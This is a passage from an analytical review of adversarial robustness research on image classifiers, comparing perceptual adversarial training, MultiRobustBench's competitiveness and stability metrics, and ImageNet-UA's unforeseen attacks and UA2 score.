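| L∞-JPEG | 0.0625 (6%) | 0.125 (16%) | 0.25 (51%) | not used |
| StAdv | 0.025 (8%) | 0.05 (17%) | 0.1 (37%) | original |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03 (14%) | 0.06 (42%) | 0.12 (75%) | original (0.06) |
| PPGD | 0.25 (7%) | 0.5 (9%) | 1 (25%) | 0.5 |
| LPA | 0.25 (14%) | 0.5 (27%) | 1 (45%) | 0.5 |

The ImageNet-100 tests used the medium budgets. For StAdv on CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues refer to the original budget, but Xiao and colleagues did not set one. The number presumably comes from Jordan and colleagues' limit. In *perceptual-advex*, the study's code repository, the CIFAR-10 evaluation runs StAdv and ReColorAdv at their default settings.

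Across the 21 combinations of attack and budget, average AlexNet-based LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with perceptibility. L2 distance had a correlation of 0.88, according to the slides. With so few combinations, this difference is weak evidence that LPIPS is the better measure. The design also favours high correlations, because each attack appears at three sizes and any sensible distance grows with size.

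The study's results can be used to match budgets across attacks with different units, by choosing the sizes that people notice equally often. The medium budgets for L∞, L2, JPEG and StAdv are well matched, since workers noticed these attacks in 11 to 17% of pairs. But they noticed ReColorAdv at its medium budget in 42% of pairs, more often than L∞ at its large budget. ReColorAdv's small budget, at 14%, would have been a closer match. LPA at 0.5 is not truly imperceptible, since workers noticed it in 27% of pairs.

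Matching budgets by eye also gives different results from Kang and colleagues' calibration. They paired an L∞ budget of 4 with an L2 budget of 600 and a JPEG budget of 0.25, while matching by eye pairs the same L∞ budget with an L2 budget of 1,200 and a JPEG budget of 0.125. The workers saw only ImageNet-100 pictures, so their judgements don't calibrate the CIFAR-10 budgets.

### Results on ImageNet-100

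All the classifiers were ResNet-50 networks, and AutoAttack supplied the L∞ and L2 attacks. The union column in the table covers the five attacks to its right, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Unaltered | LPA | Union | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 |
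| L2 | 75.3 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 |
| StAdv | 77.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 2.4 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7 | 1.6 | 25.5 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Union accuracy was 0.5% after L∞ training, 12.3% after L2 training and 32.5% after self-bounded PAT. Most of PAT's advantage over L2 training came from higher accuracy against StAdv and ReColorAdv. L2 training did slightly better than PAT against L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks.

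Laidlaw and colleagues also report each classifier's mean accuracy over the attacks it had not trained on, which is 31.5% for L2 training and 46.4% for self-bounded PAT. These means cover different attacks. The published figures are consistent with counting LPA, which fools almost every classifier, towards the mean for L2 training but not for PAT. Over the four attacks that neither classifier trained on (L∞, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv), L2 training averages 39.2% and PAT 48.6%, which narrows PAT's lead from about 15 points to about nine.

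Under AlexNet-bounded LPA, the best classifier in the table had only 2.4% accuracy. Accuracy under LPA depends heavily on which network defines the distance. PAT-trained classifiers had 40 to 54% accuracy when they defined their own distance, depending on the projection method, but only 2 to 4% when AlexNet defined it. AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large, so Laidlaw and colleagues set the self-bounded budget at half the AlexNet one. The difference in scale is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

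### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 tests omit the JPEG attack, so the union covers four attacks. One row shows a classifier trained on all four, using whichever attack produced the highest loss at each step.

| Training | Unaltered | PPGD | LPA | Union | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
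| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
| All four attacks | 84.0 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 21.9 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6 | 26.6 | 9.8 | 27.8 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 |

Self-bounded PAT matched the union accuracy of a classifier trained on all four attacks, without training on any of them and in about a quarter of the time. AlexNet-bounded PAT had even higher union accuracy, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was more than ten points lower. Both versions were far weaker against L∞ attacks than a classifier trained on L∞.

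AlexNet-bounded PAT reached 64.5% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 53.9% for the classifier trained on StAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PAT did better because its training included larger changes. When they retrained the StAdv classifier with double the budget, its accuracy under the original StAdv attack rose to 76.1%. Doubling ReColorAdv's budget in the same way raised accuracy from 65.0% to 81.2%. Much of PAT's advantage over specialised training therefore came from the modest budgets used in that training.

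The StAdv and ReColorAdv accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. The paper gives 200 steps for its test attacks, but the published CIFAR-10 command runs these two for 100. In Laidlaw and Feizi's earlier experiments, increasing the steps from 100 to 300 lowered an L∞-trained classifier's accuracy under ReColorAdv from 55.4% to 50.6%.

The LPA results also show a weakness in the training itself. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet-bounded PAT trained with a budget of 1, twice the test budget of 0.5 in the same distance. LPA was therefore a seen attack for this classifier, yet its accuracy under LPA was only 9.8%. Either the ten steps of Fast-LPA used in training miss most of the harmful images, or the robustness does not extend to images outside the training set.

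### Were the test attacks unforeseen?

PAT trains on a set chosen to contain most of the imperceptible changes to an image, and the tests use attacks that are also meant to be imperceptible. A sceptic could object that PAT has, in effect, trained on the test attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues present this overlap as the purpose of the method. A defender who cannot list future attacks can still prepare for changes that people do not notice, which most of those attacks will make. On this view, LPIPS is useful because it gives the five attacks similar distances, so a moderate budget can cover them all. Under L∞ or L2, the distances vary so much that a budget wide enough for all five would ruin training.

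As further support, the study shows that nearly every ImageNet-100 picture vulnerable to L2 or StAdv attacks is also vulnerable to LPA. This overlap is weak evidence because LPA fools at least 97% of pictures on every classifier in the study's ImageNet-100 table, so almost any group of pictures would show a similar overlap.

The study's distance measurements are a better answer. On CIFAR-10, the attacked test images were on average 13% beyond the training budget of AlexNet-bounded PAT and 76% beyond that of self-bounded PAT. Most of them were therefore probably outside the range nominally allowed in training, although the training attack, Fast-LPA, can exceed the budget too.

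In the same experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the training budget. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4 in self-bounded PAT, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 4.9%, and accuracy under StAdv fell from 46.4% to 10.3%. They chose different budgets for the two versions of PAT because the test attacks had different average distances under the two networks. The test attacks therefore influenced the defence through its budget, even though training used no StAdv or ReColorAdv images.

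The claim does not extend to changes that people can plainly see. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude attacks such as adversarial patches, which may be obvious to a viewer without changing what the picture shows. Their tests on random corruptions give some idea of how PAT handles more visible changes. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, PAT lost less accuracy overall than L∞ or L2 training. On the weather effects, though, self-bounded PAT had a relative error of 0.60, slightly worse than the 0.56 of an ordinary classifier. These effects are random rather than adversarial, but the result gives no reason to expect PAT to resist attacks such as Fog and Snow.

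LPIPS can also be attacked, because it is computed with a neural network. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) found L∞ changes of 0.05, about 13 levels out of 255, that pushed nearly every ImageNet-100 validation picture beyond an LPIPS distance of 0.5. They call such changes nearly imperceptible, but the Mechanical Turk workers had noticed L∞ changes of only 8 levels in 39% of pairs, so part of the increase in LPIPS distance may reflect differences that people can see.

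Ghazanfari and colleagues then trained a hardened version of the distance and used it to bound PPGD and LPA. At a budget of 0.5, the new attacks reduced the accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 PAT classifiers to between 0.0% and 4.3%. The hardened distance gives much smaller values for the same L∞ change, so 0.5 probably allows larger alterations than before. Ghazanfari and colleagues judged from example pictures that the alterations were invisible, without running a study like the one on Mechanical Turk.

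## MultiRobustBench (2023): nine attacks at twenty strengths

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack at twenty strengths each, 2,880 evaluations in all, and ranked the classifiers on a public leaderboard. Testing at many strengths shows how quickly accuracy falls as an attack grows stronger, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure because they tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers at one budget per attack.

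### Knowledge sets

Dai and colleagues define the problem as a game. Its basic unit is the perturbation function, which takes an image, its label and a classifier, and returns the most damaging image within some threat model. L2 changes of up to 0.5 give one perturbation function, and L2 changes of up to 0.51 give another. The game runs as follows:

1. The environment fixes a set K of perturbation functions that can occur at test time, a knowledge set K_learner for the defender, and a threshold γ.
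2. The defender trains a classifier h, using information only about the functions in K_learner.
3. The defender wins if the error of h over K is at most γ times the lowest error any classifier of the permitted kind could reach.

If the lowest possible error is 40% and γ is 1.25, the defender wins with an error of 50% or less. Comparing against the lowest possible error keeps a defender from losing just because the attacks are too strong for anyone. The error over K can be the average over the attacks, the error under the worst attack, or a list of errors with a separate threshold for each attack.

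The relation between the two sets gives three cases:

- Under full knowledge, K and K_learner are the same. Most work on resisting several Lp norms at once assumes this.
- Under partial knowledge, K_learner contains some of the functions in K.
- Under no knowledge, the sets have nothing in common. For example, a defender might prepare for imperceptible changes and then face conspicuous adversarial patches.

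Dai and colleagues place unforeseen attacks under partial knowledge, the case they consider most realistic for image classification because a future attacker can still use today's attacks. But unforeseen attacks also occur under no knowledge, because any attack in K that is missing from K_learner is unforeseen.

Comparing sets of functions can mislead. If a defender trains on L2 changes of up to 0.5 and the attacker uses only L2 changes of up to 0.25, the two sets have no function in common, yet training covered every image the attacker can produce. *Position*, which Dai wrote with three co-authors a year later, compares the images instead, so a mismatch exists only if the attacker can produce images outside the defender's threat models.

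### The attacks and their strengths

Each attack has twenty evenly spaced strengths, from one step above zero to a maximum. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the largest budget used to train any classifier on the original leaderboard.

| Attack | Step | Maximum | Largest training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.5 | 30 | 7.84 |
| L2 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.031 (8/255) |
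| StAdv | 0.005 | 0.1 | none |
| ReColorAdv | 0.005 | 0.1 | none |
| Elastic | 0.05 | 1 | none |
| L1-JPEG | 1 | 20 | none |
| L∞-JPEG | 0.01 | 0.2 | none |
| LPIPS | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the LPIPS attack, a picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both PPGD and LPA. Dai and colleagues intended all nine attacks to leave the picture's true class visibly unchanged. Unlike Kang and colleagues in 2019, they did not match the attacks' strength ranges to one another.

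The leaderboard lists the share of tests that each classifier's training covers, counting unaltered pictures as the 181st test. Training on L2 changes of up to 0.5 covers four of the L2 strengths and unaltered pictures, or 5 of 181 tests (2.76%). Training on L1, L2 and L∞ together covers 16 tests (8.84%), and PAT covers 21 (11.60%). StAdv, ReColorAdv, Elastic and both JPEG attacks were unforeseen for all 16 classifiers.

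To save time, Dai and colleagues searched for the lowest strength at which an attack on each image fooled the classifier. A stronger attack can make every change that a weaker one can, so this strength determines the outcome at all twenty. The search halved the remaining range at each step, so it needed at most five attacks per image.

MultiRobustBench also ran only two parts of AutoAttack for the Lp norms, omitting the black-box Square Attack, and gave StAdv and ReColorAdv 20 optimisation steps, compared with 100 or more in the PAT study. Some of the accuracies are therefore probably too high.

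### The competitiveness ratio

The competitiveness ratio, or CR, compares a classifier's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achievable under that attack. Write acc(h, P) for the robust accuracy of classifier h under attack P, and acc\*(P) for the best achievable accuracy. The leaderboard uses two versions:

average CR(h) = 100 × average over P in K of [acc(h, P) / acc\*(P)]

worst-case CR(h) = 100 × minimum over P in K of [acc(h, P) / acc\*(P)]

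Nobody knows acc\*(P), so Dai and colleagues estimated it by adversarially training three ResNet-18 networks on each attack and averaging their robust accuracies. ResNet-18 is fairly small, which made the training feasible but, as with UAR, favours defences built on larger networks, and CR can even exceed 100.

Unlike UAR, average CR divides at each strength separately, so the strongest attacks count as much as the weakest.

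The leading classifier had an average CR of 67.76 over 181 tests. A classifier could get the same score by matching the reference networks on about 123 tests and getting every picture wrong on the other 58, or by reaching about two-thirds of their accuracy on every test. One that matched them on every test except the twenty Elastic ones, where it got every picture wrong, would score 89.

The best worst-case CR was 3.30. If the reference networks were 60% accurate under the attack that produced this minimum, the classifier's own accuracy would be 0.033 × 60% ≈ 2%. *Position* reports the score as 3.3% robustness, but the classifier's accuracy must be lower than that, since no reference network is 100% accurate.

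### The stability constant

Dai and colleagues also wanted a classifier's accuracy to change little between a seen attack and another of similar difficulty. They defined the difficulty s(P) of an attack as the error of the ResNet-18 networks trained on it. The stability constant, or SC, is

SC(h) = maximum of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

where P₁ is a seen attack and P₂ any other attack whose difficulty differs from it by at most three percentage points. Lower values are better.

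PAT had an SC of 5,823. For example, two attacks would produce this value if their difficulties differed by 0.01 points and PAT's accuracy differed by 58.23 points between them.

Accuracies cannot differ by more than 100 points, so an SC of 5,823 requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by no more than 0.017 points. Difficulty is averaged over three networks, each tested on the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, so the difference is at most five of 30,000 predictions. Retraining the reference networks could easily change such a small difference several times over, and the SC with it. The small difference also explains why narrowing the three-point limit to one point generally left the scores unchanged.

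Comparisons between classifiers with the same training attack are safer. The four classifiers trained on L2 had SCs of 457.71, 904.71, 940.29 and 1,110. All four values could come from the same pair of attacks, whose difficulty differs by seven pictures in 30,000. If so, the classifiers' accuracies under the two attacks differed by 10.7, 21.1, 21.9 and 25.9 points respectively, so the SCs rank the classifiers meaningfully. MultiRobustBench's website likewise advises using SC only to compare defences with the same training threat model.

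One classifier, trained on random changes instead of adversarial ones, had an SC of just 1.75. "No attack" counted as its only seen attack, and few attacks were close enough to that in difficulty for comparison, so the low score doesn't show that it was unusually stable.

### Good averages, near-zero minimums

The table gives the top three classifiers on each of the two original leaderboards.

| Ranked by | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | CR |
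|---|---|---|---|
| Average | L1, L2 and L∞, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average | L2, with a million synthetic pictures | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average | L1, L2 and L∞ | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case | PAT, with a penalty on unequal outputs | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case | PAT | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case | Random changes only | 72.14% | 2.47 |

Dai and colleagues interpret the averages as progress. The classifier trained only on L2 averaged about two-thirds of the accuracy of networks trained on each attack, though its training covered under 3% of the tests. But a worst-case CR of 3.30 implies an accuracy below 3.3%, whereas guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Every classifier on the leaderboard therefore did worse than random guessing under at least one attack.

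The three classifiers with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on average CR and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered pictures. Dai and colleagues suggest that accuracy on unaltered pictures may trade off against worst-case robustness. But the three classifiers' worst-case CRs are all close to zero and differ by less than one point, so their ranking means little in practice. A program that labelled every picture "cat" would be right 10% of the time under any attack, so its worst-case CR would be at least 10, far higher than that of any classifier in the table.

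Spatial attacks, which move pixels, lowered scores the most. The best average CR over the twenty Elastic strengths was 38.48, from a classifier trained on L∞ attacks with synthetic data. Against StAdv, the best average was 50.35, from PAT. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues say the worst-case scores generally come from spatial attacks.

The reported minimums do not include the strengths at which they occurred, but these were probably near the top of the range. A classifier with an average CR of 38.48 against Elastic must have kept a considerable part of the reference accuracy at some strengths, and accuracy can only fall as strength increases.

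### Size, data and training length

Dai and colleagues trained their own networks so they could separate the effects of network size, extra data and training length. They tested these networks with weaker Lp attacks, so the scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

Smaller networks generally did better. With PAT, L2 or L∞ training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 had higher CR than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, although earlier work had found that larger networks help against a single Lp attack. Dai and colleagues suspect that large networks overfit to the attacks they train on. With PAT, however, the larger networks tended to have better worst-case scores against StAdv and ReColorAdv.

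Adding a million synthetic training images raised average CR under every type of training, and a PAT-trained ResNet-18 reached 69.14. The effect on worst-case CR was negligible for PAT and L∞ training, negative for L2 training and positive for training on all three norms. With PAT, the extra images improved worst-case scores against the norm-bounded, JPEG and LPIPS attacks but clearly lowered them against StAdv and ReColorAdv, a loss that the average alone doesn't show.

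As training continued over 200 passes through the data, average CR generally rose while worst-case CR fell. For L2 and L∞ training, most of that fall came in the first 50 passes. An untrained network guesses, so it keeps about 10% accuracy under any attack, but it becomes possible to fool as it learns to recognise pictures. In PAT, the Elastic attack alone caused the decline, and the worst-case score improved against every other type of attack.

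### Fragile classifiers or impossible attacks

A near-zero CR doesn't rule out that the attacks were too strong for any useful classifier. A reference network can keep 10% accuracy under any attack by naming the same class for every image. If it did so, a normal classifier with 0.3% accuracy would have a CR of 3, even though no useful classifier could have done better. The worst-case finding therefore depends on how well classifiers trained on the strongest attacks do against them.

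The low Elastic scores reflect fragile classifiers, since networks trained against this attack do well. In their 2019 calibration, Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured 58.2% accuracy under Elastic at ε = 1, the maximum in MultiRobustBench. Dai and colleagues used the same default settings for the attack but a different network. At that strength, the attack can move pixels by at most one pixel before smoothing, in a picture 32 pixels wide, which should rarely change what a person sees. A classifier with a CR of 3.30 there would be about 2% accurate on pictures that a network trained against Elastic labels correctly more than half the time.

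The strongest L∞ attacks are harder to justify as a fair test. Their maximum of 0.1 is 25.5 levels out of 255, about three times the usual limit. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that some CIFAR-10 pictures look partly like another class after a change of 16 levels, and that a change of 32 often alters the label a person would give. They see no practical relevance in robustness at 32 levels.

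Training for these sizes also works less well. Kang and colleagues measured 46.5% accuracy at 16 levels and 23.1% at 32, using targeted attacks. Addepalli and colleagues measured only 26.7% at 16 levels for a network trained at that size, using a stronger, untargeted attack.

Theory does not rule out better results. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) calculates the lowest loss any classifier could achieve, given how far apart the pictures of different classes are. For CIFAR-10 under L∞, this minimum stays at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, twice the MultiRobustBench maximum. The result shows only that the pictures in the dataset remain separable, not that a network can learn to separate them or that a person would still recognise them.

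It is less clear whether a single classifier could resist all nine attacks. Each reference network was trained on one attack, so worst-case CR compares one classifier with a set of specialists. When Dai and colleagues added Elastic at ε = 0.7 to PAT, the worst-case scores followed much the same course as without it. The joint training of Kang and colleagues had also worked poorly with Elastic at large sizes. Part of the problem may therefore be that current methods cannot combine these defences, even when the defender knows the attacks.

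That possibility matters for the conclusion that *Position* draws from the worst-case score. The paper considers one fixed model unlikely to resist all present and future attacks, and urges researchers to build defences that can be updated quickly after deployment. Such an update would have to make the model resist the new attack without reducing its accuracy on unaltered pictures or its robustness to older attacks. The Elastic experiment suggests that this may be difficult even when the defender has the new attack's code.

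### The leaderboard since 2023

Dai and colleagues planned to add new defences, stronger attacks and other datasets. In December 2025, the MultiRobustBench site still used the same nine attacks at twenty strengths and covered only CIFAR-10. A column for the amount of computation had been added.

The leaderboard has grown beyond the original 16 classifiers, however. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) quotes an added entry, a fine-tuning method called E-AT, with an average CR of 52.17.

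Wang and colleagues also scored their own method, which trains on one attack at a time and chooses the next according to how much each has recently helped. Its training attacks included Elastic, JPEG, PPGD and all three Lp norms, so its training covered far more of the suite than that of any classifier on the 2023 leaderboard. Its average CR ranged from 51.89 to 61.87, depending on the network. On the wide network used by the 2023 leaders, it scored 61.05, while the best leader trained without extra data scored 63.54. The method needed only about a twelfth of the computation. The comparison includes no worst-case scores, so it doesn't show whether a classifier trained on Elastic and many other attacks still falls below random guessing in the worst case.

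## ImageNet-UA (2023): eighteen new attacks bounded in their own parameters

All nine attacks in MultiRobustBench came from earlier papers. Kaufmann and colleagues assembled nineteen attacks for ImageNet-UA, released the same year, and counted eighteen as new. The exception is Elastic, which they adapted from StAdv. Four of the eighteen (JPEG, Fog, Gabor and Snow) had appeared in some form in the 2019 version of the paper, so about fourteen were new in 2023.

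Many of these attacks are easy to see. Wood draws rings across a photograph, and Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over it. Laidlaw and colleagues had limited their study to changes that people tend not to notice. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a real attacker need not hide the change, and require only that a person can still tell what the picture shows.

### Limiting the settings of an effect

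All nineteen attacks share one design. A fixed function A draws the alteration, and the attacker controls its settings δ, which the researchers call latent variables:

z = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and p = 2 or ∞

Here x is the original picture and z the altered one. In Snow, for instance, δ specifies the brightness of the snowflakes. The threat model is the set of all pictures that A can produce from x with settings inside the limit.

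To find a harmful picture in this set, the attacker runs PGD on δ instead of on the pixels. This works because A is differentiable, so the attacker can use calculus to work out how changing δ changes the altered picture and, through it, the classifier's loss.

Since the limit applies to δ, the pixels can change by far more than any usual Lp budget allows, which makes these attacks non-norm-bounded. The limit is also strict, unlike the penalty in StAdv. Kaufmann and colleagues avoided attacks that rely on image-generating networks, which are often unstable and hard to bound, and attacks that need a slow brute-force search. Most of their own attacks take little longer to run than ordinary PGD.

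In ordinary PGD, setting δ to zero gives back the original picture, but Wood's rings remain even when their settings are at zero. Kaleidoscope likewise adds its polygons before any optimisation starts. Part of the damage from such attacks therefore comes from the fixed pattern rather than the attacker's search.

### Wood and Snow step by step

Kaufmann and colleagues build the Wood attack as follows:

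1. Take a coarse grid of m × m points and give each point two numbers, a horizontal and a vertical shift. These numbers are δ.
2. Bring δ back within the budget ε if it has gone over.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture by interpolation, so that every pixel has its own shift.
4. Apply the shift to each pixel's coordinates, measure the resulting distance r from the centre of the picture, and compute sin(r)^β, where β is a fixed setting. Without any shifts, this produces concentric rings like those in a tree trunk.
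5. Multiply the picture by the ring pattern.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the grid from step 1, update the grid, and repeat.

When β = 1, a pixel with a value of 200 that lies 5 pixels across and 12 down from the centre is at a distance of 13. Since sin 13 is about 0.42, the rings darken it to 84. If the attacker shifts its coordinates outwards by 0.05, the sine rises to about 0.47 and the value to 93. Most of the change to this pixel comes from the rings, but across a whole picture the attacker can tailor thousands of these small shifts to the classifier.

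Snow works differently:

1. Start with a grid in which nearly every entry is zero. Each non-zero entry will become one snowflake.
2. Pass a convolutional filter over the grid, which replaces each non-zero entry with a small flake-shaped patch. The entry's value sets the brightness of the patch.
3. Add the flakes to the picture.
4. Use PGD to change the non-zero entries, under an L2 limit.

The attacker can brighten the flakes that mislead the classifier and dim the others. Under an L2 limit of 15, the settings could be 1 for 225 flakes or 0.5 for 900, since both give an L2 norm of 15.

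The main test has six other attacks. JPEG, Gabor and Elastic work much as they did in the 2019 version. The other three are:

- Glitch greys the picture, splits it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels independently within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope overlays randomly coloured polygons and optimises their inner colour and the brightness of the pixels along their borders.
- Pixel divides the picture into square blocks and optimises how strongly each block fades towards its average colour.

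### Eight attacks for testing, eleven for tuning

Kaufmann and colleagues chose these eight core attacks for their effectiveness against both small and large networks and for their diversity. For example, they found that Elastic and Pixel add mostly fine detail (high spatial frequencies) to a picture, while Wood and Snow add mostly broad patterns (low spatial frequencies). They did not repeat the 2019 check of which attacks give correlated scores.

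Defenders may not use the core attacks in any way, so the remaining eleven attacks are provided for tuning their methods. The eleven work like a validation set, with the core attacks as the test set. They include Fog, motion blur, polka dots, grey prison bars, whirlpool-shaped warps and a blend with a picture of another class.

The separation is imperfect because some tuning attacks resemble core ones. Whirlpool moves pixels, as Elastic does. Kang and colleagues found in 2019 that scores against Fog, Snow and Gabor were correlated, yet Fog is in the tuning set and the other two are in the core set. A defender who tunes on Fog may therefore be preparing for two of the eight core attacks. The tuning attack Edge runs ordinary PGD on the pixels along object outlines, so it is arguably norm-bounded.

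Each attack has a low, a medium and a high budget. The table gives those for the core attacks on ImageNet.

| Attack | Low | Medium | High | Norm on δ | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 1/255 | 3/255 | 6/255 | L∞ | 80 |
| Elastic | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | L2 | 100 |
| Wood | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | L∞ | 80 |
| Glitch | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | L∞ | 90 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | L∞ | 90 |
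| Pixel | 3 | 5 | 10 | L2 | 100 |
| Snow | 10 | 15 | 25 | L2 | 100 |
| Gabor | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | L∞ | 100 |

Kaufmann and colleagues tried many step sizes to make each attack as effective as possible, but they had no rule for matching budgets across attacks. The 2019 version matched budgets using the accuracy of specially trained classifiers. If a classifier is 14% accurate under Snow and 43% under Elastic, the gap may reflect the chosen budgets as much as any weakness to snow.

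### The UA2 score

The benchmark's score is Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2. It starts from an expected value over pictures and attackers:

E over (x, y) and A of [ min over z in S_A(x) of 1{f(z) = y} ]

S_A(x) is the set of pictures that attack A can make from x, y is the correct label, and f is the classifier. The term 1{f(z) = y} equals 1 if the classifier labels z correctly and 0 if it does not. The minimum is therefore 1 only if the classifier gets every picture in the set right. Kaufmann and colleagues let A be any of the eight core attacks with equal probability, which turns the expectation into a plain mean:

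UA2 = (1/8) × [Acc(A₁, ε₁, f) + … + Acc(A₈, ε₈, f)]

The formula describes an attacker who picks one of the eight attacks at random and then optimises it fully against the classifier. An attacker who could choose the attack would do more damage. The score has three versions, one for each budget level, and UA2 without a label refers to the medium-budget version.

Unlike the 2019 score, UA2 needs no reference classifiers, so adding a new attack requires no training. It is also stable across repeated evaluations. Over five different random starts, its standard deviation was 0.1 points for one ResNet-50 network and 0.04 points for another.

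### Could people still recognise the pictures?

A low UA2 counts against a classifier only if the attacked pictures still show the same objects. To check this, Kaufmann and colleagues paid online workers to label original and attacked pictures in a multiple-choice test. Four workers judged each picture, and the majority answer counted. Workers could mark a picture as too corrupted to label.

| Pictures | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous |
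|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% |

The paper gives an average of 91.2% for attacked pictures, a drop of 4.2 points, though the eight listed figures average 90.75%. Seven of the eight attacks, all except Glitch, left pictures about as recognisable as before. Workers gave up on 16% of Glitch pictures but mislabelled only about 4%, so Glitch seems to destroy information more often than it misleads people, which makes a classifier's errors under it somewhat easier to excuse.

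Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that classifiers are still far from matching people, since the best one scores below 30%. The gap is real, but the tasks differ. The workers picked from a list of options they knew included the right answer and could look up unfamiliar labels, whereas an ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes.

### L2 training against L∞ training

The table shows results on ImageNet at the medium budget, in per cent. DINOv2 is a large vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. ConvNeXt-V2 is a modern convolutional network, also pretrained with self-supervision.

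| Test | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, L∞ (8/255) | ResNet-50, L2 (5) | ViT-base, L∞ (4/255) | ConvNeXt-V2-large | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
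| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 |
| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 27.7 |

L∞ training raised the UA2 of a ResNet-50 from 1.6 to 10.0, and L2 training raised it to 13.9. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend L2 training as the baseline that new defences should beat, and warn that the usual focus on L∞ may mislead. L2 training also did better when the two kinds of training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by similar amounts. An L2 budget of 3 gave 62.8% accuracy on those pictures and a UA2 of 12.2, while an L∞ budget of 4/255 gave 63.9% and 7.9. At the smallest budgets, the two kinds had the same accuracy, 69.1%, and the same UA2, 6.4.

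However, the difference between 10.0 and 13.9 comes entirely from the JPEG attack. The mean over the other seven attacks is 10.4 for L∞ training and 10.2 for L2 training. The JPEG result is believable, because Laidlaw and colleagues had found a similar gap on ImageNet-100, but it supports only the narrower claim that L2 training helps against changes to JPEG coefficients.

On CIFAR-10, L2 training again had a higher UA2 than L∞ training, 45.8 against 41.5. When the researchers trained on a set of synthetic images about 1,000 times larger than CIFAR-10, L2 training lost its lead, scoring 51.2 against 51.5, although both methods used smaller budgets than before.

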